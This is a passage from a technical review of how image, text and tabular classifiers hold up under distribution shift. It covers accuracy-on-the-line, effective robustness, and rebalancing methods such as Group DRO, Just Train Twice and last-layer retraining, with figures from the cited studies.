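| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs from WILDS, pre-trained models | new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap photographs from WILDS, models trained from scratch | new locations | 0.536 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 | – |

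On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Ensembles also tend to fall on the same line as single networks.

These R² values are high partly because the models vary so widely. When some were trained on 1% of the data and others on all of it, their accuracies differ so much that a line can fit almost perfectly and still rank the best few models wrongly. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50, for example, ordinary accuracy did not predict accuracy on corrupted images.

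### A case where the line must appear

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple model of a shift. Two equally common classes form round normal clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ. The shift changes the centre μ to pμ + qΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to rσ. The new probit accuracy is

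(p/r) · (θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ) + (q/rσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is the old probit accuracy times p/r, and p/r is the same for every classifier. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero. All linear classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope p/r.

The proof requires Δ to be independent of θ, so the shift cannot depend on what the classifier learned. The linear trend can disappear if an adversary who knows θ chooses Δ, or if the shift changes the shape of the class distributions. The second case may explain the poor fit under Gaussian noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

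### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a new training method can raise OOD accuracy just by raising ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy that a model has beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models, converted back to percentages.

Suppose the line has slope 0.8 and offset −0.4, and a model scores 90% in-distribution and 78% out-of-distribution. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so the line predicts a probit of 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.4 = 0.63, or an accuracy of 73.4%. The model's effective robustness is 78 − 73.4 = 4.6 percentage points.

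A model can have positive effective robustness without being useful. Miller and colleagues point out that random guessing can lift a model above the line. On the same invented line, a ten-class model with 95% ID accuracy has 82% OOD accuracy. If it guesses at random on half of the images, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 46%. The line predicts 36.3% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the guessing has produced an effective robustness of almost 10 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, which here is −36 points.

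The two measures also give conflicting results in practice. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst frame among near-identical frames of a video. Models trained to resist adversarial alterations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but this training lowered the OOD accuracy of the ResNet-50 versions by an average of 8.5 points.

In Taori and colleagues' tests on unaltered photographs, most methods designed for robustness gave little or no effective robustness. The main exception was training on much more data, which still gave at most about 2 points on ImageNet-V2. Tests with artificially corrupted images were a poor substitute for new photographs, since effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 across models.

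Effective robustness also depends on a model's training data. The line describes models trained only on the ID data. A model also trained on data from the OOD test domain can score above the line without generalising any better, which explains part of CLIP's effective robustness on drawings.

### From a line to a rule for developers

If the line holds, a developer can choose the model with the highest ID accuracy, and anything that raises ID accuracy also raises accuracy under shift. Wenzel and colleagues drew this conclusion in a large 2022 study of fine-tuned models, and advised practitioners who want robustness that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". Miller and colleagues, however, answered "No" when they considered whether researchers should work only on ID accuracy, because some shifts show no line. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS, models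 with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital.

Choosing among those models by ID accuracy neither helps nor hurts OOD accuracy. It would hurt if OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, which is possible in theory. In the 95/90 example, if the spurious feature is right only half the time in the test data, the classifier with the higher ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of 50%, while the other still has 90%. Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off in their data.

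Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze their features and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each to use different features. Within almost every network, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, but the penalised layers widened it and made the inverse correlation obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy also rose with ID accuracy over part of the range, which suggests that it peaks and then falls as the classifier fits the ID data more closely.

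Such a slope is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary layers with ten passes, and put all ten networks on one graph, they got a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Keeping only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy can also hide the slope, because it discards the models that could reveal a trade-off. One benchmark paper tuned every method for ID accuracy, got 98–99% for all of them and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy.

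Teney and colleagues found that higher ordinary test accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift on four of five further datasets, though the strength of the pattern varied. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a set of research abstracts from different years. On CivilComments it was pronounced for fine-tuned networks but minimal when only the last layer was trained. On old yearbook portraits it appeared only among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, hospital readmissions, the relation between the two accuracies was mostly positive.

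The evidence from Waterbirds and the abstracts is weaker than it looks. For each training run, Teney and colleagues marked the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy and the one with the highest OOD accuracy. The second can never have higher ID accuracy than the first, so this comparison would show a trade-off even if the checkpoints differed only by chance. The Camelyon17 result does not have this problem, because the opposite movement of ID and OOD accuracy recurred across networks. It shows that a developer can lose OOD accuracy by training to gain the last fraction of a point of ID accuracy, but not how often this happens in other applications.

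### Label noise and nuisance features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one set of conditions that can reverse the relation. They consider a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few signal features, which determine the label, and many irrelevant nuisance features. The shift adds a random amount to the nuisance features but does not change the signal features, so a classifier that ignored the nuisance features would lose no accuracy.

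If some training labels are wrong, a classifier can reach 100% training accuracy only by memorising the mislabelled examples with nuisance features, because the signal features predict the correct labels. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more mislabelled examples, so the classifier puts weight on more nuisance features, even as its estimate of the signal improves.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the weights on the m nuisance features that the classifier uses all have sizes between τ and M. Second, the shift on average pushes against those weights, with a strength of at least γ per unit of weight. Third, the classifier's score for any input that it labels positive is at most C, which is no more than τγm. If the random parts of the shift are independent across features, with a spread of at most σ, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction negative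 is at least

1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / 2σ²M²)

For example, suppose τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C/m = 0.2. With 20 nuisance features, the shift reverses at least 59% of the positive predictions, and with 100 it reverses at least 98.9%. Each feature has a small effect, and these effects add up faster than the random variation.

The second condition is harder to meet. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. More data then raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. However, they built the shift from the trained classifier's own weights, moving every nuisance feature in the harmful direction. This is the adversarial case that Miller and colleagues' theorem excludes. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle of the shift, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy was negative below 45 degrees from the worst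 direction and became more positive towards 90 degrees. A random direction in 299 dimensions is nearly always within a few degrees of 90, so a shift unrelated to the classifier would not make the relation negative.

A real shift can work against a classifier without an adversary if the classifier relies on a spurious feature. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where they linked five kinds of object to world regions in 90% of the training data and tested on images from later years. They fine-tuned about 400 networks under several conditions:

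| Training condition | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fitted completely | positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted completely | negative |
| Noisy labels, not fitted completely | positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, fitted completely, no link between object and region | almost none |

The negative relation therefore needed noisy labels, a spurious correlation and enough training to memorise the noise. The noise was also extreme, affecting each label with probability 0.5. In a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation was positive at low noise and negative only at higher levels. Early stopping and stronger regularisation are easy precautions for a developer with noisy data, since the relation stayed positive among networks that had not memorised the noise.

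### Searching for images on which better models do worse

A line based on average OOD accuracy can also hide images on which the relation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record which OOD examples each one classifies correctly. Each example j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent looks for the weights that minimise

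corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, after a probit transform. The second keeps the selection close to a chosen size S.

A search over so many examples could easily find a set that suits only the models it used. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose between versions of the selection and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%. In Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the correlation at a new location was 0.89 for all 6,122 images and −0.77 for a selected 1,000. The selected bobcats were often half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others tended to stand in the centre of a daylight picture. For chest X-rays from a new hospital, the correlation was 0.86 for all 71,433 images and −0.60 for a selected 55,000.

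The next table gives the largest selections that Salaudeen and colleagues count as negative. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column covers an equal number of examples, the ones that the most models got wrong.

| Test data | All examples | Selected | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, most misclassified |
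|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
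| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The chest X-ray figure of −0.46 conflicts with the −0.60 that the same paper gives for a selection of that size. The result for a selection of 50,000 is more convincing, with a correlation of −0.83 and a rank correlation of −0.87. For PACS and one Camelyon17 hospital, the sign flips under rank correlation, although Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. The headline result for Terra Incognita is also much weaker under rank correlation. On the 1,000 images with a correlation of −0.77, the rank correlation is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18.

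Random selections kept a strong positive correlation on every dataset, except at some very small sizes, so taking a subset does not by itself make the correlation negative. Selections of the most-misclassified examples are a less useful control. Their correlation is exactly zero at many small sizes, probably because every model gets all the examples wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. On VLCS, their correlation of −0.23 is too close to OODSelect's −0.33 to distinguish the two.

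### How much a selected subset proves

The negative correlations are unlikely to be due to chance in the search, because they also appear in held-out models. For chest X-rays, the result also held when the search and the final test used different families of architecture, although its strength changed. It is harder to determine how many images are affected and why.

A selection of 55,000 images can show a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy even if better models do better on most of those images. Suppose that for each extra point of ID accuracy, accuracy falls by 3 points on 20,000 images and rises by 1 point on the other 35,000. The average change is (20,000 × −3 + 35,000 × 1) / 55,000, or about −0.45 points, so the correlation for the whole set is negative. OODSelect can always enlarge a selection by adding images with a weak positive relation, as long as the negative ones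 still outweigh them. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so the practical loss could be small.

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the subsets to spurious correlations, but wrong test labels could have the same effect. If a photograph of a bobcat is labelled "coyote", a good model will answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong, while a poor model may answer "coyote" and be marked right. This pattern would carry over to new models, so testing on held-out models cannot rule out label errors. The most-misclassified control cannot rule them out either, because wrongly labelled images need not be the ones that most models miss.

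Some evidence favours the explanation that the models learned the failure from the ID data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, the correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels had caused the failure, they should have hurt the better vision-language models too. However, those models may have seen the public datasets during pre-training. In the chest X-rays, one category of lung-lining disorder made up 68% of the selection and 61% of the full set, a modest difference that does not identify a shortcut. Using language models to describe the selected photographs gave inconsistent results.

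Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation. That wording fits this evidence better than the "is often" in another version of the abstract. A developer can use the published subsets as extra tests, but should look at the images and labels before trying to remove a supposed shortcut.

### Estimating accuracy without test labels

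Even where the line holds, a developer needs its slope and offset, and fitting them directly takes labelled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate them without OOD labels, using the agreement between two networks, which is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction. Where accuracies lie on a line, agreements between pairs of networks do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreements on unlabelled data and apply it to a model's ID accuracy. If the fitted slope is 0.8 and the offset −0.4 on the probit scale, a model with 90% ID accuracy should score about 73% on the new data.

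Networks can also agree because they share a shortcut. If they all classify animals by the ground, they will all call a cow on sand a camel, and their agreement will make the accuracy estimate too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict OOD accuracy without labels, found that the predictors failed under strong spurious correlation, when developers most need a warning. Labelling a random sample of 100 images from the new setting is often more useful, since it estimates accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points whatever the shift.

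Vision-language models such as CLIP often have higher OOD accuracy than ordinary image classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, so a single line relating ID to OOD accuracy does not fit both. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) replaces ID accuracy with a measure of how serious a model's ID mistakes are. For each mistake, it measures the distance to the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the predicted and true classes in a class hierarchy such as WordNet. Mistaking a Dalmatian for a poodle therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for an umbrella. With this measure, both kinds of model fall near one line. The measure needs no OOD data, but it depends on the hierarchy, and WordNet's is not based on appearance.

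## Rebalancing the training data or the loss

Ordinary training weights groups by size, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set get only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. The simplest remedy is to increase that weight.

### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that depends on its group:

(1/n) Σᵢ w(gᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

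Here gᵢ is the group of example i. If w(g) is the group's test share divided by its training share, β_g / α_g, then the expected value of this sum is the loss on the test distribution. Developers who don't know the test shares usually aim for equal ones. With equal shares, each waterbird on land in Waterbirds gets a weight of about 21 and each landbird on land about 0.34, a ratio of 62.

Resampling changes how often examples appear in training. In Waterbirds, oversampling draws each waterbird on land 62 times as often as each landbird on land, which on average has the same effect as reweighting the loss. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

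A developer who has only class labels can balance the classes in the same ways. In Waterbirds, however, 95% of each kind of bird would still have the matching background. Balancing the groups also removes this correlation.

### Group DRO

Group size is only a rough guide to which groups need more weight. Group DRO uses their losses instead. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights, and after each batch of data it updates them:

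q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

L_g is the average loss of group g in the batch, and η is a step size. An ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g then updates the network.

Suppose four groups have weights of 0.25 each and losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. The exponentials of η times each loss are 1.010, 1.030, 1.083 and 1.221, which add up to 4.345, so the new weights are 0.232, 0.237, 0.249 and 0.281. One step changes little, but if the losses stayed the same for 20 steps, the worst group would have 87% of the weight. In practice, its loss falls as its weight rises, and the weight moves towards whichever group now has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer per pass through the data than ordinary training.

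Inverse-size weighting and Group DRO differ most when a small group is easy or a large one is hard, as in MultiNLI. In *Just Train Twice*, ordinary BERT scored 80.4% on the smallest group, entailments with a negation, but 77.0% on contradictions without one, which make up 28% of the training pairs. Weighting by inverse size reduces the influence of those contradictions even though the model does worse on them. This may explain why Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on MultiNLI with equal sampling of the groups, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with Group DRO. Equal sampling did much better on the image datasets, reaching 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO.

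### Why the weights can stop mattering

Reweighting can lose its effect once a network fits every training example. If a classifier gets an example right by a large margin m, measured in log-odds, its loss is about e^(−m). A weight w changes this to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. For the ratio of 62 in Waterbirds, ln w is about 4.1. When a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, training keeps reducing the loss by scaling up the parameters, and the margins grow without limit. A fixed difference of 4.1 then becomes negligible. For linear models, Sagawa and colleagues point out that the weighted and unweighted solutions end up in the same direction, that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin.

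Group DRO has a similar problem, because when every training loss is close to zero, so is the worst group's loss. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured with and without extra regularisation.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the training data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
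| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without extra regularisation, Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but had little or no advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI. The extra regularisation was either a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one or early stopping. Both keep the margins finite, so the weights on examples matter again. The network can then no longer fit every example, and the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while Group DRO reached 97.5%. The strong penalty without Group DRO therefore lowered the worst group's accuracy. For BERT, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

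Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the penalised Group DRO network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

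Subsampling depends less on regularisation than reweighting does because it changes the share of training images that are exceptions to the shortcut. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorise about 5% of the training images, however heavily they are weighted. After subsampling it would have to memorise half of them, so the background no longer helps it fit the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier that has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. Subsampling the groups led the classifier to use the core feature, while reweighting worked only if training was stopped at the right time.

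### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training data. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated λ times. Training of the first network must stop early, because a network that fitted all the training data would leave no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well.

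JTT assumes that the first network will learn the shortcut and therefore misclassify the images where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. However, the published figures imply that more than half of the error set were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. *Just Train Twice* attributes this to the rarity of waterbirds overall. Removing these images from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the classes. Replacing every error with a random image from the same group gave almost the same accuracy as the original error set (86.0%).

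In the original experiments, JTT improved WGA over ERM by an average of 16.2 points across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, about three quarters of Group DRO's gain. When hyperparameters were chosen by average accuracy instead of validation WGA, JTT's WGA fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below ERM's. The validation set with group labels could be small, though. On Waterbirds, JTT reached a WGA of 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

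### Simple balancing against more complex methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared both methods with plain balancing. They tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times and selected the best one by WGA on validation data. "Resampled" in the table means that batches contain, on average, equal numbers of examples from each class or group.

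| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Classes resampled | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Classes subsampled | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Groups resampled | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
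| Groups subsampled | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over subsampling the groups comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling was about seven times as fast. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying group subsampling first. Their advice doesn't extend to subsampling the classes, which did worse than ERM on average.

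JTT's advantage over ERM shrank from 16.2 points to 0.6, mainly because the ERM baseline was much better. On CelebA, ERM scored 79.7% in the later experiments and 47.2% in the original JTT experiments, although both teams tuned it for worst-group accuracy. The wider search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings probably explains much of the difference. A developer with group labels for validation should therefore tune ERM thoroughly before concluding that a more complex method helps.

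### Which kinds of shift rebalancing helps with

SubpopBench covers more kinds of shift than these four datasets do. The table shows the worst-group accuracy (WGA) that Yang and colleagues measured when the methods had no group labels. Group DRO, resampling and reweighting therefore used classes in place of groups.

| Method | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | MIMIC-CXR | MultiNLI | NICO++ | Mean of all twelve |
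|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 41.7% | 82.1% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
| Group DRO | 68.3% | 74.7% | 83.1% | 67.4% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Resampling | 74.1% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| Reweighting | 69.6% | 73.7% | 83.1% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 25.0% | 63.6% |
| JTT | 48.3% | 60.4% | 82.6% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 30.6% | 60.1% |

Most of Group DRO's average gain over ERM comes from one dataset, CheXpert, where about 90% of the examples belong to one class. Group DRO gained 33 points on CheXpert, and without that dataset its mean gain would be 2.0 points instead of 4.6.

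Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but barely help with attribute imbalance or unseen attributes. They also tested balancing the data for only one part of the network at a time. Balancing the data for the final classifier raised WGA by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered WGA by 0.4 points when the test attributes were new. Balancing the data for the features helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. Deep feature reweighting, which rebalances only the last layer, had the highest mean in the benchmark (66.2%).

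Most of this pattern follows from what rebalancing can change. Balancing the classes makes the class term in Bayes' rule equal for every label, and balancing the groups also sets the attribute term to 1. Neither adds new examples, so rebalancing doesn't much help a network trained on few images of cats in the dark, and if an attribute is missing from the training data altogether, there are no examples of it to reweight.

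The lack of group labels also affects the results. MultiNLI has three classes of equal size, so balancing them changes almost nothing. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reproduces SubpopBench scores for MultiNLI with group labels, where Group DRO reached 76.0% and ERM 66.8%. Rebalancing can therefore help on a dataset that Yang and colleagues list under attribute imbalance. MetaShift, the only dataset that they list under spurious correlation alone, gained just 1.0 point from Group DRO without group labels. The larger gains on CelebA are probably due in large part to its class imbalance.

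### Adding a penalty on the features

Weights cannot represent a missing group, but a penalty on the network's features can use what the other groups reveal about the shortcut. The method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, called SCER, averages the features of each group. Differences between groups with the same label but different attributes give a spurious direction, and differences between groups with the same attribute but different labels give a core direction. SCER adds two terms to the worst-group loss:

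total loss = worst-group loss + λ_spur · S − λ_core · C

S measures how strongly the final classifier relies on the spurious direction, and C how strongly it relies on the core direction.

The clearest gains were on coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, adding the two terms raised WGA from 70.7% to 72.8%. When it matched in 99%, WGA was 56.0% for SCER and 38.7% for Group DRO. Another test removed one of the four groups from training, so one label appeared in only one colour. WGA was then 59.6% for SCER, 44.1% for Group DRO and 9.7% for ERM. The other label still appeared in both colours, so the network could learn from it how colour affects the features.

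The evidence from real photographs and text is weaker. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds. The SCER paper compares this with 78.6% for Group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for a well-regularised version of Group DRO. SCER also scored slightly below their result on MultiNLI (76.8% against 77.7%), but above it on CelebA (91.4% against 88.9%). SCER needs group labels for training, although these can be inferred.

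### Why equal shares are not always best

A developer who can collect or label only a limited number of examples has to decide how many should come from each group. Pan and colleagues studied this with a simple model in which a core feature and an attribute each produce normally distributed measurements. They calculated the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 mixtures of four groups and scored it by its mean group accuracy. Equal shares of the four groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%.

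In this model, the best classifier ignores the attribute whenever it is equally common in both classes. Suppose cats and dogs are each half of the training data, and 80% of the photographs of each were taken by day. The four groups then make up 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% of the data, but the best classifier is the same as with four equal groups. A real network might still classify the night-time photographs less accurately.

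Pan and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 or BERT on 343 mixtures from each of four datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many unequal mixtures performed about as well as the balanced one, and some beat it. With so many mixtures, some will beat it by chance, so the finding that many performed about as well is more reliable.

They then used the model to calculate which change in the group shares would raise mean group accuracy fastest. This requires an estimate of how easily the network can distinguish the classes and the attributes. On 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images, oversampling to equal shares gave a WGA of 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without resampling, while oversampling to the calculated shares gave 54.1%. The test was favourable because they had chosen a starting mixture for which their theory predicted a large advantage over balancing. For subsampling, the reported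 WGA was 83.7% with equal shares and 84.8% with the calculated ones. At least one of the figures for equal shares must be wrong, because the mean group accuracy reported for the same model is 77.7%, and the mean cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

Equal weights can also be a poor choice because estimates from a small group are noisy. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work this out for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts. If the smaller group has a share p_train of the training data and p_test of the test data, the best total weight for it is approximately

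p* = (p_test + κ p_train) / (1 + κ), with κ = σ²(d + 1) / [n δ² p_train(1 − p_train)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features, n the number of training examples and δ the difference between the intercepts. With little data, κ is large and the best weight is close to the group's training share. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data, with 99 features and σ² = δ = 1, its best weight is about 37% with 5,000 training examples and 49% with 100,000.

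For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues start from the usual weights and adjust them to reduce the loss on held-out data. They tested this on the last layer of ResNet-50 and BERT, using five methods on each of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The adjusted weights improved the target measure in 12 of 15 cases, at a 10% significance level. The gain exceeded one point in five cases and was at most 5.6 points. Gains were generally larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest minority groups.

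### Worst-group training for tabular models

Kim and colleagues applied worst-group training to TabPFN-3, the pre-trained network for tables. The network predicts a new row's label by assigning attention weights to the labelled rows and adding up the weights for each label. In their simulation with two large and two small groups, only 23% of the attention weight for the median row from a small group was on labelled rows from its own group.

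Their method changes 8,320 parameters that control this attention, 0.016% of the network. It needs no group labels, because it clusters the network's features within each class and treats the clusters as groups for Group DRO. After training, the median share of attention within small groups rose to 56%.

On five standard tabular datasets, including census and bank marketing data, average worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Training the same parameters with ERM gave a WGA of only 47.3%, so the improvement came from the objective. Much of it may be due to class balance, however, because clustering within classes stops the more common label from dominating the loss. The method also produced gains of 15 to 22 points on the same datasets with four other tabular models, including TabPFN-3.5.

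The gains were smaller on ACS Income, US census records that Kim and colleagues used to test prediction within and between states. Average WGA rose from 66.8% to 71.1% within states and from 64.2% to 68.3% between them. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN-3 already had a WGA of 77.0%, the method reduced it to 70.9%. A developer should therefore compare the adapted model with the original on data from the intended setting, with group labels if possible.

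## Retraining only the last layer

Rebalancing during full training changes every parameter of a network, even if only the last layer is at fault. That layer is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results, so a network that has learned to recognise both the bird and the background can fail because the background's weights are too large. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed changing only these weights. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

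1. Train the network normally on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the features and discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer, by logistic regression, to held-out data in which all groups are equally large.

The held-out data usually come from the validation set. DFR uses every example from the smallest group and randomly draws the same number from each other group. In Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total, to train a layer with 2,048 input features. To limit overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and average the weights learned from ten such draws. The strength of the penalty is the only hyperparameter.

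| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every dataset, DFR either beat Group DRO or came within three points of it, and it needs group labels only for the validation set. However, DFR would improve on Idrissi and colleagues' well-tuned ERM by only 7 to 9 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

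### What ordinary training had already learned

To find out whether the frozen features include the core feature, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and then tested it, without retraining, on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
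| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

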